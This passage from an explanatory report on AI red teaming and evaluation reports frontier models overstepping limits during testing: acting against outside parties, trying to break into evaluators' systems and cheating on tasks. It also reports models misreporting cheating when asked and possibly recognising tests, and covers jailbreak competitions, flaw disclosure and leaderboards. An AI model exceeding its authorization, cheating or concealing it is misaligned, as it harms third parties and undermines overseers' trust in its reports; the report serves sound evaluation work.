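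Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. This isn't a good estimate of how often the model would do so elsewhere, because the filters were off, most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, and some agents built on what others had left.

The problem behaviour started on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not flag unusual data leaving a test system until the morning of 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. A stopping rule is of limited use if nobody is watching for the condition that triggers it. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a similar point from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

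In this incident, AISI had privileged access to the developers' models, but neither AISI nor the developers could consent on behalf of the people the agents targeted. The software platform GitHub confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service.

AISI now says that evaluators should assume a capable model may try to go beyond what it is authorized to do. It is adding controls on which parts of the internet an agent can reach, real-time monitoring that can block actions, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Tighter controls could make a test less realistic, since a human attacker could use the whole internet. In most tests, though, an agent that needs a few tools could download them from an approved list.

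### When the model cheats

Telling the agents to leave outsiders alone might have helped, but AISI already had evidence that models break explicit rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published earlier in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The models had to find a hidden sequence of characters in a simulated network, and they were expected to hack only within set limits.

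Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates for five models, each tested over 475 runs:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With this many runs, a gap of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance, though the gap between the top and bottom of the table probably isn't. AISI saw no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and suspects that training methods matter more.

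In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems by running code on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert. AISI then strengthened those systems' security, but this wouldn't have protected outsiders, whom other agents began to target later that month.

Cheating can make a measurement nearly meaningless. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated:

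| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR didn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It used other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. Publishing all three estimates was good practice, because a reader who saw only one wouldn't have known how much it depended on the counting rule. METR also thinks that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so these rates may not apply to other tests.

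Evaluators have several ways to check for cheating, none of them sufficient alone:

- **Asking the model.** The models in AISI's tests didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.
- **Reading its reasoning.** Models often cheated without writing anything about it. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.
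- **Automated monitoring.** AISI had a language model review the full record of each run. Staff refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating they had found by hand. It may still miss some, so the rates in the table are minimums.
- **Manual review.** AISI staff also read transcripts before publishing any capability result. To the best of AISI's knowledge, no successful cheating remains in its published results, but a check can't rule out cheating that it failed to detect.

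AISI worries that faster releases will leave evaluators too little time for these checks. An agreement that gives evaluators a week with a model should therefore set aside part of that week for reading transcripts.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment. Charnock and colleagues mention a related concern from Apollo Research that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might have reflected awareness of the test rather than honesty.

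Recognising a test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI can't tell how far its agents believed the scenario was fictional. If an agent thought the software maintainer was part of the exercise, its behaviour would be weaker evidence that it would deceive someone it knew was real. So evaluators can't correct for test awareness by assuming every model is a little more dangerous than it appears.

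The model's reasoning may show that it suspects a test, but the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that it doesn't. Evaluators with white-box access could look for signs of deliberate underperformance in the model's internal activity, which researchers have tried on openly available models. Developers can also compare test results with the model's behavior in ordinary use, when it has less reason to suspect a test.

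METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring of the model's use inside the company had found bad behaviour, and that OpenAI had shared the incidents. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning, since that could teach it to hide its intentions. But METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Testing for this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't get in a typical test before release.

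### What developers must do, and what they have promised

The EU Code contains the most detailed commitments on access. As Charnock and colleagues read it, signatories should give evaluators at least 20 business days for most evaluations. They should also provide the model's standing instructions, training data and past test results where these are relevant to the risk and the method. For monitoring after release, they must provide the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' reasoning. Evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4, much less than 20 business days.

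The US framework is voluntary and covers only models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. Under the June 2026 executive order, developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The US maximum of 30 calendar days is only slightly longer than the EU minimum of 20 business days.

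The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it didn't disclose the document, the tests or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still hadn't published the framework in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders can't judge what a successful test under it would mean. The government already had some influence over releases before the framework was ready. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that it was starting with a limited preview for trusted partners at the government's request.

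The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 has wider support but less detail. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including the UK, France, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, and noted that the US, China, Google and Meta hadn't signed.

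Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols. Developers commit to having ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which is relevant to incidents like AISI's. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing practice. The Call sets no minimum time or access, so a developer could give an evaluator three days with a chat window and still claim to have kept the promise.

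## Coordinating the exercise and acting on its findings

Giving testers access and time achieves little if nobody fixes what they find. Suppose one of the shop's contractors uses a test account to ask the refund chatbot for a €40 refund, and receives it. The next day she opens a new conversation, asks for a refund on the same order, and receives it again. She tries the same thing with two other orders, and the chatbot refuses both times.

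### One finding, from discovery to closure

The testing software should log all three attempts automatically, including the two refusals. The contractor adds what the log can't show, such as what she was trying to do and why she thinks the payment was wrong.

Someone on the control team then repeats the whole sequence on new test accounts, with the same version of the chatbot. Suppose the second refund goes through in 6 of 20 attempts. Some companies set a minimum success rate for the attacks they accept. OpenAI's safety bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports, accepts attacks that hijack a user's AI agent only if they work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). A minimum like that saves staff from investigating flukes, but it would also exclude the shop's double refund, which worked in 30% of attempts.

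Two other testers have reported double refunds, one in Dutch and one on a gift card. The control team asks an engineer whether all three have the same cause, but doesn't tell the testers about one another's findings while they are still working independently. If the gift card refund runs through different software and the team merges the reports, it loses track of that fault before anyone has fixed it. Linking the reports is safer than deleting the apparent duplicates. It also keeps a record that three people found the problem separately, which suggests that customers will find it too.

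The judges rate the severity and write down their reasons. The shop loses only €40 each time, but the trick takes no skill, so the loss could grow quickly if someone described the trick on social media. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. People who receive reports told the researchers they need to know whether a flaw is already public, but only two of the 12 forms included that question.

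Next, the control team assigns the finding to the fix owner, the developer's product manager. The fault might lie in the chatbot, in the shop's payment system or in a language model that the developer rents from another company, and the people responsible for each might assume that someone else will fix it. The finding therefore needs one person's name and a date, even if that person later passes it on. OpenAI's safety and security teams can move reports between their two bounty programmes, so a reporter who picks the wrong one needn't start again.

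The developer should make the payment system reject a second refund for the same item rather than train the chatbot to refuse the contractor's wording, because the payment system's check works even when someone has manipulated the chatbot.

The contractor retests the repair with her original messages and some new ones. If the repair had changed nothing, the chance of 20 failed attempts in a row would be less than one in a thousand. But if it had only reduced the success rate from 30 to 10 per cent, that chance would still be about 12 per cent.

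Someone from customer service then checks that the repair hasn't broken anything else. For example, a customer who returns two faulty items from one order should get two refunds, but a badly written rule might block the second. Running the same honest requests before and after the repair would reveal this. The engineers should also retest earlier findings, in case the change has reopened one. Finally, the control team, rather than the fix owner, closes the finding and records whether the developer fixed the problem, made it harder to exploit or accepted the risk.

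Outside researchers have often had no such process. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found that developers' public responses to reported weaknesses were muted and that most of the weaknesses persisted. They describe one "rare exception", in which researchers had made ChatGPT reveal some of its training data. OpenAI made that attack less likely to succeed, but only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after first telling the company.

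### What AI testers can learn from cybersecurity

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. It draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the AI papers described a pre-engagement stage, in which testers and their host agree on what the testers will do. All of the AI papers described attacks on an AI component, which none of the cyber papers did. Academics often test a public model with no host to negotiate with, so the review may make company red teams look less organised than they are.

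Cyber red teams agree on goals and rules of engagement with the host before they start. They also agree on what the host will receive at the end, such as a written report or a demonstration that engineers can rerun. Sinha and colleagues describe this as part of a wider mutual accountability, and list what each side owes the other:

| The host | The testers |
|---|---|
| States the scope, the threats that matter most and the results it wants | Put the host's goals first, and use their experience to improve the rules |
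| Gives legal protection to good-faith testing | Stay within the agreed limits |
| Publishes a disclosure policy, and allows publication after a grace period | Report weaknesses in line with that policy |
| Settles who will warn other affected organisations, and keeps the testers informed | Send the warnings if that is their job, and otherwise ask what has happened |

The last row would give the shop's contractors the right to ask, six weeks later, whether anyone has fixed the double refund.

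Cybersecurity also has a stronger reporting culture than AI. Testers are responsible for demonstrating a weakness and making a fair case for how much it matters, and the host works with them on a remedy. In AI, according to Sinha and colleagues, leading developers' usage policies often don't protect good-faith research, and researchers often skip the standard steps for disclosing what they find.

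A programmer can often fix an ordinary software flaw with a few lines of code, but many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. For example, researchers have known for more than a decade that tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier misidentify it, but they have made little progress in preventing this.

Cybersecurity also has a few problems like this. Nobody has found a general fix for Spectre, a class of weaknesses in computer processors, so manufacturers block the attacks they know about and try to make new ones harder to carry out. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. Teams should record the general weakness as a class and each specific case as a separate finding, and design systems that stay safe when the model fails. In the shop example, the developer can fix "the chatbot pays twice" within a week, even though "customers can talk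 the chatbot into things" may stay open for years.

Sinha and colleagues oppose the separate disclosure centres and bounty programmes that some people want for AI, because attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the model or in the software around it. This argument is convincing for an assistant that can send email or pay refunds, but less so for a chatbot that gives bad advice to an honest user, because no attacker is involved. Sinha and several of her colleagues are also recommending a system that their own institution helps to run. They work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT, an established centre for coordinating the disclosure of software flaws.

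### Generative Red Team 2

In August 2024, a public event at DEF CON tested whether a reporting process borrowed from software security would work for a language model. At the previous year's event, participants had scored by getting a single bad response. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explained that the organisers now wanted more than that because no model is right every time, so a developer can dismiss any single failure as bad luck.

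Participants tested OLMo, an openly available model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a model that screened for harmful requests and responses. They received a model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it should perform. As CSET (2024) reported, a flaw meant behaviour that significantly violated this card, and participants had to show statistically that it was likely to recur. According to the card, the model would refuse at least 95 per cent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single offensive answer wouldn't contradict that, but a refusal rate of 80 per cent over a few hundred suitable questions would.

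In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) describe the event from the judges' perspective. They had put unachievable claims on the card so that participants would have plenty to disprove. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports. Human judges from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, assessed each report's significance and evidence, and whether it contradicted the card.

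McGregor and colleagues say the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* puts the total at $7,850, shared among 48 people. Neither source gives the number of accepted reports, though it was probably at least 48.

Most reports failed the first check, in which judges looked for quick reasons to send a report back before a full review. The most common reason was that the participant had shown a known type of failure once instead of a systematic flaw. Many participants came from cybersecurity, where one successful break-in is enough proof.

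The judges changed the rules on the first day to keep these people interested. They offered $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for a systematic one. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards by disguising what the user wants. By the end of the day, the judges had stopped paying $50 for those. One security engineer was annoyed first by the demand for more evidence and then by the new exclusion, but he kept talking to the judges, learned to show systematic failures and earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

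In *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, CSET researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer describes winning his first bounty for a failure that involved Japanese and Korean. On the second day, the organisers required reports in English because the judges had trouble grading other languages. The rule made judging manageable but excluded failures like the one he had found.

A conversation with an organiser convinced Shea-Blymyer that the real target was the model card. The card did not mention legal advice, so he asked OLMo to summarise laws that didn't exist, and it made up their contents. He submitted eight such prompts with statistics on how often each one worked. The judges asked for 20, so he wrote 12 more, and the report won the prize for the best single submission.

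The Allen Institute responded by adding a warning to OLMo's model card about professional advice. McGregor and colleagues believe this substantially reduces the risk that responsible users will repeat the mistakes of lawyers who have filed AI-invented cases in court. That seems optimistic, because the model hadn't changed and a lawyer using a chatbot built on OLMo might never see the card. The event also produced jailbreaks that the institute hadn't known about and could use to improve later versions.

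While reading the reports, the judges discovered that the organisers had set up WildGuard to send harmful requests back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo didn't always follow. The judges had expected WildGuard to block these requests outright. Many of the reported flaws depended on this setup, and participants had no way of knowing about it. Those flaws were real, but they may not occur when the same two models are connected differently.

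Because some judges worked for the developer and had a stake in the outcome, volunteers took the participants' side in discussions, and AI Village had promised independent experts for disputes. The complete log of prompts and responses protected the developer because participants couldn't quote only the failures. Spot checks showed that several participants had made claims their own data didn't support. The software didn't let participants label each response as safe or unsafe, and McGregor and colleagues consider such labeling the most valuable feature to add.

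Sven Cattell, who leads AI Village, concluded in the *Almanack* that public red teaming can't work while developers document their models' intended behaviour so poorly. He wants permanent disclosure programmes like those for ordinary software. The event supports his point about documentation, since the organisers had to write a new model card before anyone could show that the model violated it.

Company programmes have since moved in this direction. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) identified nine AI vendors whose policies clearly set out how they receive, assess and fix reported flaws. OpenAI's safety bounty, which opened in March 2026, accepts reports of harmful behaviour that isn't a conventional security weakness, but excludes jailbreaks except in occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risks. OpenAI's staff assess the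 reports, and the company announced no independent appeal like the one AI Village had promised.

### Flaws that several companies share

When one company fixes a flaw, other companies' models may still have it. According to Sinha and colleagues, Google released models with a training-data weakness that OpenAI had already dealt with in ChatGPT.

AI models seem to share weaknesses often. In a red-teaming competition that CAISI studied with the security company Gray Swan, some families of attacks worked on several models, according to NIST. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. If a company with strong defences keeps its findings private, it may therefore be withholding the information that others need most.

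Even experienced researchers may not know whom to tell when they find a flaw. At an October 2024 workshop described by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind pointed out that a weakness in a model also affects every company that builds on it, and that there is no norm for which of them to notify. A researcher who wants to notify them all may have to fill in a different form for each. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems and found forms ranging from seven fields to 53. They also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors.

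FLARE-AI is an open-source system that can prepare one report for many recipients. The reporter first says whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and the answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory. The reporter then chooses recipients from a list that includes developers, government agencies and public databases of AI failures. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

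So far the flaw-reporting system is more of a prototype than a working network. According to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), the July 2026 demonstration version delivers reports to only a few organisations. Nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### Joint testing

Government institutes are well placed to notice shared flaws because they test models from several developers, as AISI does with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. But if an institute finds the same weakness in two companies' models, confidentiality agreements may prevent it from telling either company about the other. These agreements should specify when the institute may warn a third party.

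Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced agreements with CAISI and AISI in May. With CAISI, the company plans to develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing. With AISI, it will study dangerous capabilities, the safeguards against them and how chatbots behave in sensitive conversations. Microsoft argues, plausibly, that governments have national-security expertise that companies lack. The announcement included no results, but Microsoft promised to share what it learns.

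In July 2026, Microsoft also launched the External Red Team Alliance. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the company has given money to 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists, for instance in a particular language or type of attack, who can join its tests. The labs may spend the money as they like, which helps protect their independence and also means they needn't test any Microsoft product.

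The sums may be modest. The University of Washington received $25,000, according to Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*. That could fund some useful experiments, but not a permanent testing team. The specialist network will probably matter more for Microsoft's own red teaming, provided the specialists' findings reach someone who can act on them.

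### Legal protection for good-faith testers

The shop's contractors have written permission, but a researcher who tests a public chatbot uninvited usually doesn't. In 2022, the US Department of Justice said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. CyberScoop reports that the bug bounty company HackerOne is now trying to extend similar protection to people who study other AI flaws, such as unsafe or unintended behaviour. In January, HackerOne (2026) published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that organisations can use to authorise such testing and promise legal protection.

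The Justice Department's policy protects researchers only from criminal charges, so a company could still sue them or close their accounts. HackerOne's framework applies only to companies that choose to adopt it.

Neither offers a safe way to handle material that is illegal to possess. If a tester finds that an image generator produces sexual images of children, saving an image as evidence may itself be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems gave any guidance on this. FLARE-AI includes a question about such material at the start, does not accept it and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

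### What the report should contain

A report on the whole exercise has readers who weren't there, such as next year's testers or another company that uses the same chatbot. For the refund test, it might include the following:

| Item | What the shop would record | What readers can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The testers' brief and the judges' definition of an undeserved refund | Whether testers ignored a type of failure or looked for it and found nothing |
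| Version | The chatbot's release number, its settings, and how its filters and payment system connect | Whether the result applies to the chatbot they use |
| Access | The customer chat window, plus a copy without safeguards | What a better-informed attacker might have found |
| Budget | Three testers, 40 hours each, up to 50 attempts per goal | Whether a low success rate reflects strong defences or a short test |
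| Judge | Two people from accounts, and how often they disagreed | How many of the successes are doubtful |
| Raw logs | Every conversation, including the failures | Whether they would have judged the responses differently |

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a model's name isn't enough to act on, because the same model may behave differently on a website, through an API or inside another company's product. They also want to know where the tester was, because local law can affect what the model should do. Most of the forms asked only for the name or left the rest to a free-text box.

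### Reasons for holding details back

A full report on an unrepaired flaw can also serve as instructions for exploiting it. The danger lasts longer when nobody knows how to fix the flaw, and longer still if people can download the model, because the developer can't repair copies already on other people's computers. For such cases, Sinha and colleagues suggest waiting longer before publication and warning more organisations first.

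Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy too. Logs can reveal a product's confidential standing instructions, and competitors could quote an honest list of its failures in their advertising. These worries are understandable, but they also give a company an excuse to hide an embarrassing result indefinitely. Agreeing on a publication date before testing makes that harder. OpenAI acted on the training-data weakness only after the researchers had published, which is consistent with publicity speeding up repairs, though one case can't prove it.

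AI Village promised to publish every report, appeal, prompt and response from its 2024 event. That promise was easier to make for a fairly small, open research model than it would be for a commercial product with millions of users.

An organiser who can't publish the testers' instructions can still describe the features that vary between sets of instructions. The shop might write: "Testers received one page of instructions with a single goal, getting an undeserved refund, which was defined in two sentences. The page contained no sample attacks. Testers could not contact real customers but could choose their own approach." This description tells readers where the testers were looking and how much freedom they had, while giving an attacker almost no useful information.

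Someone who wants to repeat the exercise needs the exact text of the instructions, and an organiser who only describes them might leave out a sentence that steered testers away from an embarrassing subject. The shop could reduce both problems by giving an outside evaluator the full instructions and logs under a confidentiality agreement, and asking the evaluator to state publicly whether the description is fair.

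The shop can usually publish its instructions in full and withhold the successful messages until the developer has fixed the fault. An instruction such as "Try to obtain a refund you aren't owed" gives a fraudster no new ideas, but the message that worked might.

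## What can be concluded from the results

After the developer fixes the double refund, the online shop hires a new team to attack its chatbot. The testers make 300 attempts to get money they aren't owed, and all 300 fail. Under certain conditions, this result puts an upper limit on how often such attempts succeed, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot is safe.

### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of success, and no attempt affects any other. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n. If p were 5 per cent, 300 failures in a row would be almost impossible. If p were 0.1 per cent, they would be quite likely, at 74 per cent. Statisticians usually draw the line at the value of p that gives this outcome a 5 per cent chance:

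(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The rule of three puts the upper limit after 300 straight failures at 3 ÷ 300, or 1 per cent. The true rate could still be higher, but a higher rate would produce 300 straight failures less than one time in twenty. The contractor who retested the double refund only 20 times gets a limit of about 15 per cent.

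Whether 1 per cent is low enough depends on the harm. If 2,000 customers a year each try once to cheat the shop, about 20 would succeed, and the shop would lose €1,000 at €50 each. A developer who worries about weapons would want a far lower limit, which takes proportionally more attempts to establish. A limit of one in a million takes three million failed attempts.

### Why real attempts break the rule

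The shop's 300 messages might contain only ten ideas, each in 30 wordings. If all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the shop has really made ten attempts, and the upper limit is 26 per cent. (The shortcut 3 ÷ n gives 30 per cent, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

Good testers drop what fails and follow up whatever nearly worked. Their last attempt may therefore have a much better chance of success than their first, so there is no single p to put a limit on. Three hundred failed attempts by such a tester may be more reassuring than 300 failed random ones, but no simple formula converts them into a rate. The shop can still report how long the testers worked and what they tried.

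Testers also differ in how often they succeed. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, 4,508 participants in a November 2026 competition sent 5.7 million messages, more than 1,200 each on average. Of these messages, 2.8 per cent got past a model's safeguards, but only 1,179 participants, about one in four, ever succeeded. If every message had an independent 2.8 per cent chance, almost anyone who sent a few hundred would have succeeded at least once. Some of those who never succeeded probably gave up early, but skill probably mattered too. If an organiser had picked three participants at random, there would have been a 40 per cent chance that none of them had ever succeeded.

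Real attackers may also try things that no tester tried. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding tool in which 72 scenarios, run ten times each, produced no successful attack. An independent researcher then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of attempts. By the rule of three, 720 failures would put the attack success rate below about 0.4 per cent, but that limit applies only to attacks like the 72 scenarios, and the researcher had devised a new attack.

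The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. It obtained feasible plans for serious attacks from each in under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Like a real attacker, the GAO needed only one workable plan from each platform. A low average success rate across thousands of test requests can't rule out that a platform will produce one.

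### Estimating what two teams missed

An organiser may also want to know how many separate flaws remain, and two teams that work independently can provide an estimate. Say team A finds 40 flaws in the email assistant and team B finds 30, with 12 in common. Team B found 12 of A's 40 flaws, or 30 per cent. If B was equally likely to find a flaw whether or not A had found it, B probably found about 30 per cent of all the flaws. Its 30 flaws are then 30 per cent of the total, so the total is about 100:

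estimated total = flaws A found × flaws B found ÷ flaws both found = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the teams know of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 flaws, so about 42 remain.

Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004), software researchers adopted it in 1992 for inspections, in which several people look for faults in the same document or code. A manager can use the estimated number of faults to decide whether to inspect again.

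The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. The estimated total would have been 133 if the teams had happened to share 9 flaws, and 80 if they had shared 15, and neither overlap would have been surprising. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, therefore prefer a range to a single number.

The teams cause a more serious problem if they share leads. Suppose they swap tips halfway through and still find 40 and 30 flaws, but now have 20 in common. The estimated total falls to 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. The teams know of 50, so only 10 seem to remain. The report looks much more reassuring, even though the assistant is as flawed as before and the teams have found eight fewer flaws.

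Even teams that never speak to each other will tend to find the same easy flaws. Here is an invented case with 100 flaws, of which 20 are easy to find:

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Chance that a team finds each one | 90% | 15% | |
| Average number each team finds | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Average number both teams find | 16.2 | 1.8 | 18 |

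The estimate is 30 × 30 ÷ 18 = 50 flaws, half the true total of 100. The teams know of 42 flaws, so they would conclude that 8 remain, when 58 actually do. Flaws that neither team could find don't affect the estimate.

This seems to happen in practice. In the 2025 comparison with AI agents, the security professionals' results overlapped mainly on two weaknesses. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, likewise say that software inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions, so the method underestimates how many faults remain. In their experiment, a correction based on past experience improved the estimate. An AI developer could try a similar correction if it kept count of the flaws found after each earlier exercise.

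Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) noted in *A Comprehensive Evaluation* that few studies had compared the method's predictions of how many defects remained with the actual number. El Emam and Laitenberger (2001) found in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors* that the two-person version had been evaluated especially little, and they tested it by computer simulation.

In AI red teaming, it is also hard to decide what counts as one flaw. If the control team treats every new wording as a separate flaw, two teams' findings will barely overlap and the estimated number of flaws will be enormous. If it groups every finding under "people can talk the assistant into things", it will count only one flaw. Counting flaws by cause makes more sense, because the developer has to fix the causes.

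Splitting up the work can make the estimate of the total number of flaws too high. If team A tests only in English and team B only in Dutch, they will find few of the same flaws because they looked in different places. Giving every tester a card with a different situation improves coverage, but it makes the overlap in their findings useless for this estimate.

### Coordination or independence

Testers who share their findings can build on one another's ideas and avoid duplicating work. In the example with 12 shared flaws, the two teams might have found more than 58 between them if they had coordinated better, but the estimate is possible only because they found some of the same flaws.

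The teams can first work separately, with the same brief, and then hand their lists of flaws to the control team, which matches the flaws by cause and calculates the estimate. The teams then see each other's lists and continue together. Anything they find after that goes to the developer but is not included in the calculation.

The separate phase isn't always worthwhile. If the shop only wants a list of things to repair, the teams may as well talk from the first day. If it has to decide whether to stop testing and launch, even a rough estimate of how many problems remain is useful, provided everyone remembers that it is probably too low.

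### Three public measures of safeguards

Several organisations published comparisons of AI models' safeguards in 2026. Three of these comparisons measure such different things that a model could do well on one and badly on another.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimates what it would cost to defeat a model's safeguards. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) tested four models in July with 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques. Of these, 1,000 were drawn at random, and an experienced red teamer put together the other 500. A combination counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as biological or cyber threats.

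| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The gap between the two pairs of models is too large to be due to chance. The expert's choices also mattered a great deal. On Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert combinations worked, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones. Both sets of combinations did best in the same areas, so the expert mostly exploited the same weak areas more effectively.

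If none of 1,000 random combinations succeeds, up to 0.3 per cent of all combinations might still work, by the rule of three. With more than 100 million possible combinations, up to 300,000 could be universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), rightly calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

The automated judge was also strict. In a sample of 600 responses checked by people, it had missed 24 per cent of the real successes. At that rate, a technique that really worked on 85 per cent of requests would score about 65 per cent and not count as universal. Timm and colleagues say that the judge's errors don't affect the comparison between models. Given the size of the gap, they are probably right about the models' ranking, but all the real successes in the sample came from Gemini and Grok models, so it is not known how many the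 judge would miss from Claude or GPT.

The dollar figures apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. They also depend on what developers charge. If a developer doubled the price of its model, the measured cost of breaking it would roughly double, even if its safeguards stayed the same.

**Gray Swan** estimates the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. It takes attacks from its public competitions and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. In November 2026, Gray Swan published these results for three new models:

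| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are useful for comparing models under the same attacks. Someone who can keep trying may succeed far more often than they suggest.

Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, also counts the harmless requests that a model refuses. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the other two measures but be useless. Its Safety Index, introduced on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. One of the index's five tests is a version of OR-Bench, which includes harmless questions on sensitive subjects that models tend to refuse (Stanford AIMS Lab, *OR-Bench*).

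The weights given to different scores can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose one model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests but answers only 70 per cent of harmless ones, while another refuses 90 per cent and answers 98 per cent. If the refusal rate counts twice as much as the answer rate, the second model leads by about 93 points to 89. If it counts four times as much, the first leads by about 93 to 92.

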